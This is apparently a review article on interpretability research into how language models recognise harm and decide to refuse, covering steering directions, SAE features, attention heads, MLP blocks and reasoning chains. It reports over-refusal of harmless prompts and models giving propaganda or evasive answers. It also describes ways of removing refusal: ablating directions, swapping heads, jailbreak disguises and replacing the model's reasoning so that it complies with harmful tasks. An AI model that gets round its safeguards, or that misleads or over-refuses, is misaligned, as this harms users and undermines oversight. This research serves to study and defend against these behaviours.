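The cake result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction differs from the refusal direction, because pushing a model towards refusal words would not change its answer from "No" to "Certainly". The harmfulness direction can't be a general push towards agreement either, since it also makes models refuse ordinary harmless requests. If the direction represents harmfulness, that would explain both effects.

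The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues infer from the unchanged "No" for the cake request that the model still judges it harmless. But a direction that promotes words like "No" would produce that answer even if the judgement had changed. For the bomb request, "No" could mean that the model now treats the request as harmless, or just that the word has become more likely. The second explanation is more plausible because the direction produces refusals elsewhere, but if it is right, the answer is weak evidence of what the model has recognised.

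### Refusing or just producing the words

The LessWrong commenter jamies, who questioned the paper's "refusal rate", accepted the result for the harmfulness direction. But jamies thought the other half of the experiment weakened the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal at all, because answering "No" isn't the same as refusing.

In their reply, the researchers described the name "refusal direction" as mainly functional. They hypothesised that training teaches a model to use certain tokens when it refuses, so whether steering produces a real refusal depends on the context. jamies asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between "No" and "Certainly". The researchers expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like "No". They agreed it was worth asking whether models represent declining as such,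 or whether refusal amounts to producing refusal words.

The steering experiments in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* measure refusal by counting words, either standard refusal phrases or "No". The results support a separate representation of harmfulness fairly well, but they can't show whether the refusal direction represents a policy decision or just the opening words of a reply. It is also possible that the decision lies somewhere between the harmfulness and refusal directions and that neither captures it.

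### From harm features to refusal features

If recognition and refusal are separate, recognition should normally cause refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they looked for the SAE features that most affected refusal. To limit the search, they considered only the ten features in each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, then ranked these by their estimated effect on the first token of the reply.

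Seven features in Gemma and 10 in Llama were on the list for all seven categories. The researchers called these refusal features. They called the features specific to some categories harm features, assuming that these represent things like violence or drugs.

They then multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. As a control, they did the same to random sets containing 100 times as many features.

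| | Gemma, harm features | Gemma, random | Llama, harm features | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal-feature activation | 48% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Fall in the probability of "I" as first token | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The harm features influence the refusal features. The second row measures only how the response opens. Another experiment in the same paper changed one group of features while holding the other at its original values, then used a classifier to check whether the complete response was harmful. Changing the refusal features produced many more harmful answers than changing the harm features. In Llama, changing the harm features alone had very little effect.

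If the harm features affect the output only through the refusal features, changing the harm features should do nothing while the refusal features are held fixed. This is roughly what happened in Llama. In Gemma the harm features had more effect, and Yeo and colleagues suggest that some of them influence refusal directly. So at least in Llama, the evidence supports a chain from the harm features through the refusal features to the policy decision.

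The labels are less secure, because "refusal feature" means a feature that matters in all seven categories, and a feature representing harm in general would also fit that definition. The search also began with features that resemble the refusal direction, so it would have missed any that represent harm but point in a different direction, as the harmfulness direction does in Llama 2.

Yeo and colleagues also compared disguised harmful requests with plainly worded versions of the same requests. When the disguise worked, refusal features in Llama were 40% less active but harm features were only 10% less active, which fits the idea that the model still recognises the harm. In Gemma, refusal features were 73% less active and harm features 49% less active. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to weaken the model's recognition of harm as well as its refusal.

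### What else can follow from recognition

So far the only outcomes have been refusing and complying. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studies questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors, to which models can respond in other ways too. Two people coded 32 Chinese-language responses from each of the four models in the earlier probe example, and a response could fall into more than one category. The first column of the table gives each model's probe accuracy on held-out political categories.

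| Model | Probe accuracy | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

A benchmark that counted refusals would rank GLM-4-9B as the most restrictive of the four models, although it was by far the most accurate. Refusal counts can also mislead when comparing model generations. On 16 Chinese prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused 6% and Qwen3-8B refused 25%, while the two Qwen3.5 models tested refused none. Across those three generations, the average propaganda score, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00. An AI judge gave those scores, and in another test AI judges found evasion two to three times as often as a human did, so the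 order of the scores is more trustworthy than their exact values.

The human coding covers much more than a response's opening words. The coders agreed perfectly on which responses were refusals and fairly well on propaganda, but much less on evasion. Propaganda is also hard to classify as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal, because a user who asks what happened at Tiananmen Square and gets the party line has received an answer, but not the information they asked for.

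The four models treat the same topic differently, perhaps unsurprisingly given their different training, so a comparison within one model would be stronger evidence that recognition doesn't determine the response. GLM-Z1-9B comes close to providing one, since it answered all 32 political questions in English and refused 19% of those in Chinese. But Frank trained and tested the probes on a separate set of 48 prompts, so the probe results don't establish that detection was equally good on the Chinese questions. Frank also offers Yi-1.5-9B, which never refused a political question in English, as a case of detection without a refusal policy. But the table of held-out probe results doesn't include Yi, and accuracy on a probe's own training prompts is weak evidence of detection, because probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100%.

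Frank's ablation results are also weaker than the paper's summary of them. The paper states that removing the political direction made three of four models answer accurately. But in the human-coded responses from GLM, DeepSeek and Phi, 15 of 32 answers were already accurate before the ablation and 17 were accurate after it, while evasive answers fell from 6 to 4.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, behaved differently. With the direction ablated, it stopped refusing but gave the wrong event in 39% of its answers, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The direction evidently carried knowledge of the topic as well as the trigger for refusal. In this model, at least, ablating one direction could not remove the refusal policy without also impairing recognition.

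### How far apart, and in which layers?

Other groups have also distinguished recognising harm from acting on it. Zhang and Sun, in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, argue that the single refusal direction combines two processes, detecting harm and carrying out a refusal. They split it into a direction for each in order to get past safety training. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, use similar axes and find them entangled in early layers but independent in deep ones. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the similarity between the two directions varies with depth, and that it is lowest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies Sarvam-30B, a multilingual model, and finds almost no overlap at any layer between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal.

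These similarities depend on how researchers construct the directions. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity between the harm and refusal directions of 0.977 at the end of the instruction and 0.49 during the model's written reasoning. The first value is so high partly because the researchers built both directions from overlapping sets of prompts. In Yi, the similarity between the safety and political directions fell from 0.83 to 0.06 when Frank estimated the safety direction from 120 pairs of prompts instead of 8. Even a reliable value near zero wouldn't mean that two directions work independently, as the tests by Wollschläger and colleagues showed.

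The layers at which harm recognition and refusal appear are more informative than the angle between their directions. *How Models Say No* (2026) reports that a probe could detect harm in GPT-OSS-20B with 91% accuracy by layer 7 of 24, while whether the model would refuse was settled only around layer 20. In Sarvam-30B, harm becomes readable in the middle of the network, and the change that accompanies refusal then grows about sixfold between layers 11 and 18. The effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 faded before the output. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, which used quite different models, the harmfulness direction did cause refusals.

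A *recurrent-depth* model passes its activations through the same layers several times, so researchers can cut the number of loops and stop the computation between recognition and refusal. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) did this with Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. After one loop, a probe still detected harm at 96% of its full-depth level, but a measure of refusal based on judged answers fell to 16%. The model's ability on ordinary tasks also fell to 40%, so some of the lost refusal may be general damage. The two-loop result is more convincing because nearly all the answers were good enough to judge. Harm detection was back at its full level, but refusal was still at only 78%. Refusal therefore seems to need more computation than recognition.

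### When the model reasons in writing first

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. The model reads this text as it continues, so its decision whether to refuse can depend partly on what it has written. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much the text affects this decision in four such models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. If the decision came before the reasoning, answers from different chains should vary no more than answers from the same chain.

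Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, answers generated from the same chain showed almost no variation in compliance. The score was based on the final answer, including how specific and convincing the help was, so it reflects the policy decision much better than an opener would.

For some prompts, the first sentence of a model's reasoning was enough to determine whether it complied. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested different first sentences for a request about identity theft, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When the sentence described someone asking the model how to commit the crime, the average compliance score was 0.00 out of 1. When it described the model as "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the score was 0.98. Both sentences name the crime, so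 recognising it can't explain the difference. The researchers chose this prompt from those where the reasoning made the most difference, and in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome emerged more gradually.

*Beyond a Single Direction* combines edits to the text with edits to the activations. Its researchers used the same Llama model and 100 harmful instructions that it normally refuses. They steered away from refusal and varied what happened to the chain of thought:

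| Steering | Chain of thought | Instructions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written anew during steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

A chain of thought that leads towards refusal apparently keeps the model refusing even when steering pushes it to comply. Removing the chain of thought makes steering more effective, and letting the model rewrite it makes steering more effective still. In the last row, about half of that effect remains with the text alone and no change to the activations. In this experiment, the researchers judged the answers with a safety classifier instead of phrase matching, so a change in the opening words alone shouldn't count as compliance. They tested only one model and did not check which statements in the reasoning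 made the difference.

Written reasoning can also reverse GPT-OSS-20B's decision to refuse or comply. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that deliberation turned refusal on in all seven cases tried and off in six of ten. The paper contrasts this with Llama, where the decision is set early. Seventeen cases are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen.

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal about how recognition and reasoning interact. It separates three directions in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. A *harmful* vector represents the harmfulness of the prompt before any reasoning, a *mismatch* vector represents whether the reasoning fits the prompt, and a *refusal* vector separates refused prompts from answered ones.

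Steering with the harmful vector shifted the model's behaviour smoothly, though strong steering damaged its general ability. The refusal vector separated the two groups of prompts best, but steering with it made the model deliberate endlessly. Choosing the vector that best separated the prompts would therefore have meant choosing the one least useful for controlling the model.

Steering against the mismatch vector made the model comply at once, and steering along it produced self-doubt and loops. When the researchers both steered with the mismatch vector and replaced the model's reasoning with harmless text, the model complied with harmful prompts on which neither intervention worked alone. They conclude that the mismatch vector controls whether written reasoning overrides the initial signal of harm. On this account, a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply because its reasoning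 treats the request as innocent and the model does not detect the conflict.

The combined result is the best evidence for that account because it includes harmful behaviour on AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks where an agreeable opening alone would achieve nothing. The loops are weaker evidence because they could come from a general disturbance, like the one that made Phi-3 Mini worse at school mathematics. They also make refusal harder to measure, since a model that never stops deliberating neither complies nor refuses.

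## Which parts of the network turn recognition into refusal?

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so refusing must take further computation. That computation must happen in the attention heads, the MLP blocks or both, since nothing else adds to the residual stream. Researchers have found components of both kinds that affect refusal, but they disagree about what each contributes.

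### Early work on safety heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 of them. Most heads made almost no difference when disabled. But the share of requests that the model answered rose by about 60 percentage points when they disabled a single head, chosen for its effect across a set of harmful requests.

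This large effect depended on how they disabled the head. They made it attend equally to every earlier token, so it still wrote to the residual stream, but only an unweighted average of those tokens' information. When they instead shrank a head's output to almost nothing, the share of answered requests changed by only one percentage point. Removing a head's signal may disrupt refusal in this model less than distorting it, although the two procedures also selected mostly different heads.

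Zhou and colleagues also replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of its base model, and the chat model stayed nearly as safe as before. This suggests that most of what safety training changed was probably outside the attention heads.

Later work also found safety concentrated in a few heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) adds that training can spread it across more heads. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports correlational evidence that some early heads keep responding to harm during an attack. But finding important heads does not show how they depend on one another.

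### Four ways to test a head

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looks for the attention heads that connect detection of sensitive content to refusal, a step called *policy routing*. The experiments use pairs of prompts with the same structure. For example, "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" is paired with the same question about the Berlin Wall. One set has 120 political pairs on 15 topics, and another has 120 harmful requests with harmless counterparts.

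**Direct output attribution** uses the fact that the final vector is a sum of contributions. Let $d$ be the direction that raises the scores of typical refusal tokens and lowers the score of the first word of an ordinary answer. If component $c$ adds the vector $x_c$, then, leaving out a rescaling step, its attribution is

$$\Delta_c = d \cdot x_c^{\text{sensitive}} - d \cdot x_c^{\text{control}}.$$

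Attribution takes little enough compute to run on every head, but it measures only each head's direct contribution. Suppose an early head adds 0.1 towards refusal words and also causes a later head to add 3. Attribution assigns 0.1 to the early head and 3 to the later one, even if the later head would have added nothing without the early one.

**Directional intervention** changes a head while the model runs. Frank takes a direction that separates sensitive prompts from their controls, finds the closest match $q$ within the head's own activation $z$, and computes

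$$z' = z - 5\,(q \cdot z)\,q.$$

Subtracting the component once would erase it, but subtracting it five times turns a component of 1 into −4, so this test pushes the head hard in the opposite direction. The test can show that the head influences the outcome when pushed, but it is weaker evidence of what the head normally does.

Frank scores the intervention by having the model begin an answer to the control question, then measuring how improbable that text is after the sensitive question, $\ell(s)$, and after the control question, $\ell(c)$. The gap $\ell(s)-\ell(c)$ is large when the model would respond to the two questions very differently. The test measures how far the intervention lowers $\ell(s)$.

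**Activation interchange** uses the same score but replaces a head's activation with the one it produced on the matched prompt, in both directions:

$$\text{necessity} = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c).$$

Here $h \leftarrow c$ means that head $h$ receives its control activation. Necessity is positive if this replacement makes the ordinary answer more likely after the sensitive question. Sufficiency is positive if giving the head its sensitive activation makes the ordinary answer less likely after the control question. Frank calls a head with positive necessity and sufficiency a trigger candidate, or *gate*, and calls later heads that strengthen the signal *amplifiers*. Despite their names, necessity and sufficiency can both be positive without either effect being large enough to change a response.

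**Knockout** sets the output of an early attention head to zero and recomputes the direct attribution of later heads. If their contributions shrink, they depended on the early head, directly or through other components. But almost any change to an early layer disturbs later ones, so the effect should be compared with that of knocking out other heads.

### A small trigger in Qwen3-8B

The four methods give different results for Qwen3-8B. Direct attribution gives the highest scores to heads near the output. It ranks head 17 of layer 17 (L17.H17) only 292nd of 1,152 heads on the 120 political pairs, with a contribution of less than 1%. Directional intervention has its largest effects in layers 22 and 23. On an initial set of 24 pairs, L22.H7 had the strongest effect, reducing the gap by 8.8%, while L17.H17 came sixth with 1.8%.

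Frank then ran activation interchange on the ten heads that had done best under directional intervention. L17.H17 had the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency. Its effect is very unlikely to be chance, because when Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measured effects 10,000 times, no run matched its combined score, even using the best of the ten heads each time. But the effect is tiny, with necessity at 1.13% of the gap and sufficiency at 0.34%. Frank did not run activation interchange on the other 1,142 heads, so one of them could be a stronger trigger.

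Knocking out L17.H17 reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads tested, with the largest fall in L22.H7. The contribution of the remaining head, L22.H6, rose, offsetting nearly a third of the combined fall in the others. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, knocking out L17.H17 weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths and 7.7% for the most disruptive of those ten. The later heads therefore seem to depend on L17.H17 in particular, but knocking out any head would cause some of the effect.

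L17.H17's attention pattern also fits the idea of a gate. The head attends to the sensitive word on political prompts and to punctuation on the matched controls. It comes just after layers 15 and 16, where the signal for political content forms.

This may not be a refusal circuit, though. Qwen3-8B refused only nine of the 120 political prompts by the majority vote of three AI judges, and eight of them were about Tiananmen. On most pairs, then, the gap between the two prompts can't come from a refusal. It must come partly from the topic, since an answer about the Berlin Wall would be improbable after a question about Tiananmen even if the model answered both freely. L17.H17 may therefore help carry information on which event the user asked about. In Frank's earlier study, ablating the political direction in Qwen3-8B made the model describe the wrong event, which gives some reason to suspect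 this.

This objection applies less to the knockout results because they measure contributions to refusal tokens. But those tokens are only the opening words of a response, so a drop in them is not the same as a change in the model's decision to refuse or comply.

### Later heads and formatting tokens

The amplifier heads in Qwen3-8B attend mainly to formatting and position tokens rather than to the sensitive word. This could mean that refusal runs through a formatting pathway, in which the prompt's layout helps determine whether the model refuses.

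By layer 22, a template marker holds more than formatting. Earlier heads could have copied information about the request into the vector at that position at many points. Zhao and colleagues and Kissane and colleagues both found signs of refusal at the template markers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports strong signals of harmfulness at the markers that introduce the assistant's turn, and distinguishes these signals from the markers' ordinary role in the template. A head that attends to such a marker may therefore be collecting a summary of the request.

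Some attention heads that attend to formatting support refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads that focus on the empty space between two reasoning tags, which a chat template can insert when the model is not supposed to reason. Removing these heads reduced refusal, as measured by a probe, more than removing random heads did. The formatting positions therefore matter, but it is unclear whether the heads use the tags themselves or information stored at those positions.

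Attention weights are also an imperfect measure of what a head uses. A head multiplies each weight by a vector computed at that position, so a token with a high weight and a small vector contributes little. Frank swapped each head's activations at all matching prompt positions at once, so the experiment can't separate the template's contribution from the question's. Swapping only what the amplifiers take from the template positions, first between requests and then between templates, would test this more directly. The present evidence is compatible with a pathway that passes through formatting tokens, but it doesn't show that the format affects the decision.

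### From internal effects to responses

Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B also have a mid-network head that scores well on interchange and affects some later heads.

| Model | Gate candidate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

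In Phi and Gemma, the same head also ranked first in the directional intervention test, so the methods agree better than in Qwen. The knockout results are weaker. In Phi, L16.H13, which Frank names as the top amplifier, contributed more to refusal after the knockout, and another head showed no clear change. In Gemma, one of the three later heads also contributed more.

Frank screened nine larger or different models without running the knockout test, and the best candidates in these models had necessities between 1.0% and 4.7%. The choice of candidate isn't very stable. For one Llama model, the chosen candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when the number of prompt pairs grew from 16 to 120.

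These measurements don't cover whole responses, so Frank generated replies from Phi to harmful requests while intervening on different groups of heads. Two people who didn't know the conditions labelled 33 responses from each condition and agreed on 194 of the 198.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate candidate, L13.H7 | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
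| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Changing the gate candidate alone made almost no difference, although the sample is too small to rule out a reduction of up to 15 percentage points. Changing ten heads across layers had a large effect. People judged whether each response was a refusal, so the loss of an apology at the start of a reply can't explain this effect.

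The labels don't record whether the other 25 responses were useful answers, evasions or nonsense. None of the six conditions changed ten randomly chosen heads, so general damage could explain part of the fall. But the selected group had a larger effect than the group of 26, which makes damage from the number of heads changed a less likely explanation.

The internal scores also did not predict which individual responses would change, although interventions that moved the scores more reduced refusal more. Across 96 responses under the different interventions, refusal correlated at 0.43 with how strongly the activations still pointed along a direction for sensitive content. Within each condition the correlation was −0.09, with a wide margin of error. In Gemma, intervening on all the selected layers left 29 of 30 refusals by an automated count, despite the internal dependence between its heads.

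Differences in both the models and the interventions may explain why one head had a weak effect in Phi but changed the outcome of most requests in Llama-2. The large effect in Llama-2 came from making a head write misleading information. It nearly vanished when Zhou and colleagues instead shrank the head's output, which is closer to removing the head. A single head may be able to disrupt refusal without normally contributing much to it.

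### What MLP blocks add

On the 120 varied pairs, Frank attributes about 23% of the direct push towards refusal tokens in Qwen3-8B to MLP blocks. On prompts about a single topic, the share is about 61%. Frank doesn't break down the MLP contribution further. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, argue that refusal comes mostly from MLP blocks, while attention mainly supplies information about harm.

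They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-trained versions, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones with similar wording. At each layer, they asked which words the model would favour if the residual stream went straight to the output at that point. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of refusal words, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and let $\mathcal{C}$ be a set of compliance words, including "Sure", "Here" and "First". The *refusal evidence score* of a vector $h$ is

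$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $z_r(h)$ and $z_c(h)$ are the scores that the output layer would give to those words. The *refusal writing score* of an attention layer or MLP block is the amount by which its addition changes this evidence.

Suppose an MLP block raises the evidence from 1 to 4 on harmful prompts and from 1 to 2 on harmless ones. Its writing scores are 3 and 1. The difference, 2, measures how much more the block writes towards refusal on harmful prompts, because any push towards "I" that is the same on every prompt cancels out.

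In all 18 instruction-trained models, the MLP blocks wrote more harm-specific refusal evidence in total than the attention layers. Probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better using what attention added, especially in early layers. The MLP outputs also contained information about harm, but adding them to the residual stream barely made the two groups of prompts easier to separate.

Instruction training made the MLP blocks write a stronger refusal signal in every pair, but it didn't consistently make harm easier to detect. This fits the finding that Llama-2 stays safe with its base model's attention weights. In both cases, training seems to have changed how the model uses information about harm more than whether attention can supply it.

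A larger writing score could mean only that the MLP blocks write more strongly in general. To check this, Weng and colleagues replaced the refusal and compliance words with 16 control vocabularies of the same size. Eight contained random tokens, and the other eight contained tokens matched to the originals by output vector length. After instruction training, the MLP blocks wrote 4.2 times as much along the refusal vocabulary as along a typical control, up from 1.1 times. For attention, the ratio rose from 0.8 to 1.6.

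These controls rule out a general increase in strength, but they don't separate the decision to refuse or comply from the words that usually open the reply, because random tokens are rarely natural ways to start one. A stricter control would compare what the MLP blocks write for two styles of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "No", or for two ways to begin a helpful answer.

The researchers also tested other refusal vocabularies in three models, including words drawn from the models' own refusals and answers. MLP writing exceeded attention writing in 11 of 12 combinations of model and vocabulary. The exception was Qwen3-8B with eight words on each side, where attention scored 7.7 and the MLP blocks 7.2. The supposed compliance words in that case included "five" and "sentence", which probably reflect the particular tasks in the sample. The main result doesn't depend on one hand-picked list, but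 every version of the test still measures words associated with how replies begin.

The evidence that positive MLP writing increases after instruction training is stronger than the evidence for where it occurs. With each model's usual input, the last quarter of the layers contributed 23% of this writing before instruction training and 64% after. When six pairs of models received identical plain text with no chat template, the total increased in all six pairs, but the late layers' share increased in only two. Part of the apparent move to late layers therefore depends on the prompt format and where the researchers took the measurement.

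### Cutting the path between attention and MLP blocks

Weng and colleagues tested whether attention affects refusal through later MLP blocks. They took the outputs of several attention layers on a harmful prompt and inserted them into a run on a matched harmless prompt, just before the reply. They then repeated the swap while holding the outputs of selected later MLP blocks at their values from the original harmless run. If the attention layers act through those blocks, this should cancel the effect. They also ran the experiment in reverse, from harmless prompts to harmful ones.

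An AI judge labelled the complete responses. The table gives counts out of 100 with written reasoning switched off. The three numbers are for the original run, the attention swap, and the swap with the MLP blocks restored.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 → 24 → 14 | 8 → 10 → 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 → 39 → 14 | 7 → 16 → 11 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 → 58 → 16 | 4 → 22 → 5 |
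| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 → 29 → 31 | 2 → 2 → 3 |

In Gemma4-12B, swapping the attention additions made the model refuse 44 more harmless requests, and restoring the MLP blocks removed nearly all of that increase. This change in refusals is much closer to a policy effect than a change in the score of "Sorry" is. However, the swap left Qwen3.5-9B's behaviour almost unchanged. With reasoning switched on, the swap changed refusals of harmless requests by no more than two in 100 in any model tested.

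Restoring any later component might block some of the effect, so the researchers compared restoring MLP blocks with restoring attention layers at the same depths. On separate prompts, restoring the MLP blocks removed 27% of the change in refusal evidence in Llama, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma. Restoring attention removed 19% in Gemma and made the change larger in Llama and Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that MLP blocks matter more than attention at those depths.

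The restoration results are weaker evidence that the selected MLP blocks are special. For swaps from harmful to harmless prompts in Gemma, restoring a random set of later MLP blocks removed 74% of the effect, compared with 82% for the selected set. The difference was larger in Qwen3-8B, where the random set removed 30% and the selected set removed 65%.

The experiment also leaves open whether the swapped attention layers do more than detect harm. Attention had its clearest advantage in detecting harm in early layers, but the swaps used layers near the middle, such as layers 16 to 19 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. By then, heads may be moving information that already favours refusal. The results support a path from attention to later MLP blocks better than a strict division in which attention recognises harm and MLP blocks decide whether to refuse.

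### How well do the accounts fit?

The layers in the two accounts match fairly well in Qwen3-8B. L17.H17 is within the range of layers where Weng and colleagues swapped attention, and the main amplifier heads are in layers 22 and 23, close to the MLP blocks that Weng and colleagues restored. In both accounts, attention brings in information about the request near the middle of the network, and this information influences later components that favour refusal words.

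The two studies differ over what those later components are. Frank emphasises attention heads and gives MLP blocks less than a quarter of the direct attribution on varied prompts. Weng and colleagues find that the MLP blocks of the same model score 16.7 in total, while attention scores −1.9. The studies use different measures and different prompts. One uses political questions, most of which were answered, and the other uses harmful requests. If some heads push towards refusal and others push against it, individual heads can look important while attention as a whole adds little. Attention's negative contributions did slightly outweigh its positive ones across the instruction-trained models.

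MLP blocks are also much larger than single attention heads, so comparing one head with one block favours the block. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 32 heads and one MLP block. Weng and colleagues compare complete attention layers with complete MLP blocks, which is fairer but can hide a few important heads among many whose effects cancel out.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, propose a path that alternates between the two. Using prompts that differ by one word, such as "bomb" and "model", they identified *detection heads* that attend to the harmful word. They also found neurons and *refusal heads* that write along a refusal direction while the model generates its reply. In five of six models, replacing the detection heads' output on a harmful prompt with their output on a harmless one closed 20 to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. The reverse swap had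 a larger effect. In Llama-3, the exception, the first swap closed 0.7% of the gap and the reverse closed 18%.

Removing the neurons weakened the refusal heads even more than removing the detection heads did. MLP neurons therefore seem to affect refusal through later attention heads as well as by contributing directly to the output. The effects are much larger than those of Frank's single gate, but Chu and colleagues swapped a group of heads and measured the effect on other heads rather than on the probability of a response. They also built their refusal direction by averaging activations over entire replies. Since a refusal and a set of instructions differ in tone and wording as well as in policy, some of their refusal heads may carry style.

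Permanently scaling up all the selected components in Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of safe responses under newly optimised attacks from 30% to 70%, according to a safety classifier. It also made the model more restrictive, raising refusals of harmless borderline prompts from 19% to 28%, as measured by a phrase count.

Training can change which components matter, even in the same base model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: imitating good responses, imitating with written safety reasoning, and learning to prefer better responses over worse ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect was an attention head after plain imitation, but an MLP block after training with reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, MLP blocks had the largest effects under all three methods. In Gemma-2-9B, effects of similar size were spread across attention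 heads and MLP blocks after plain imitation and after preference training.

Steering single heads didn't reliably control Gemma or Llama. In Gemma it barely reduced successful attacks, and in Llama it produced repeated words and questions. Nguyen and colleagues didn't try it in Qwen3-8B because its heads had so little effect. A map of heads and MLP blocks from one chat model may therefore reflect that model's training as much as how transformers refuse in general.

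## Do refusal features set the decision or only the manner of refusing?

A language model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, needs a tool the model doesn't have, or is too vague to answer. Earlier experiments derived refusal directions mostly from dangerous requests, so it was unclear whether other refusals use the same mechanism. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues argue that different kinds of refusal have different directions, but that steering along any of them makes a model refuse about equally often. They conclude that the directions mainly affect how a model refuses, not whether it does.

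### Eleven sets of prompts, eleven directions

Joad and colleagues built 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six sets concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. One contains requests for things the model can't do, such as transcribing a recording, and another contains prompts that treat the model as if it were a person. The last comes from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

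For each set, the researchers took the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, at a position near the end of the prompt. They did this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat.

In Gemma, directions from different sets typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest value was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest. Fresh samples from a single set gave almost the same direction each time, so the differences between sets aren't just noise. The seven sets about harm formed one cluster and the other four formed another.

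Some of the considerable overlap suggested by a cosine of 0.5 comes from the method. Ten of the 11 sets use the same pool of harmless prompts, so their directions all start from roughly the same point. If the averages for harmless prompts, hate speech and incomplete requests were equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions from the harmless average to the other two would be 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5.

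*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* avoids this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own harmless counterpart. It uses 213 groups of four prompts, and the prompts in each group share a topic and a format. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist and another for the private number of a real person, while the other two are versions of these that the model can properly answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest, which is better evidence for a shared component.

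The overlap between safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge is uneven, though. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80 to 86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, but a probe trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

Over-refusal may be a separate case. Joad and colleagues built their XSTest direction, which they call an over-refusal direction, from unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. When they used harmless prompts that the model had refused, the resulting direction was less stable and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual refusal direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also reports that a single direction covers refusals of harmful requests across tasks, while over-refusal directions change with the task and span more dimensions. Ablating the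 general direction to reduce over-refusal therefore harmed safety more than it helped.

### Steering until the model refuses almost everything

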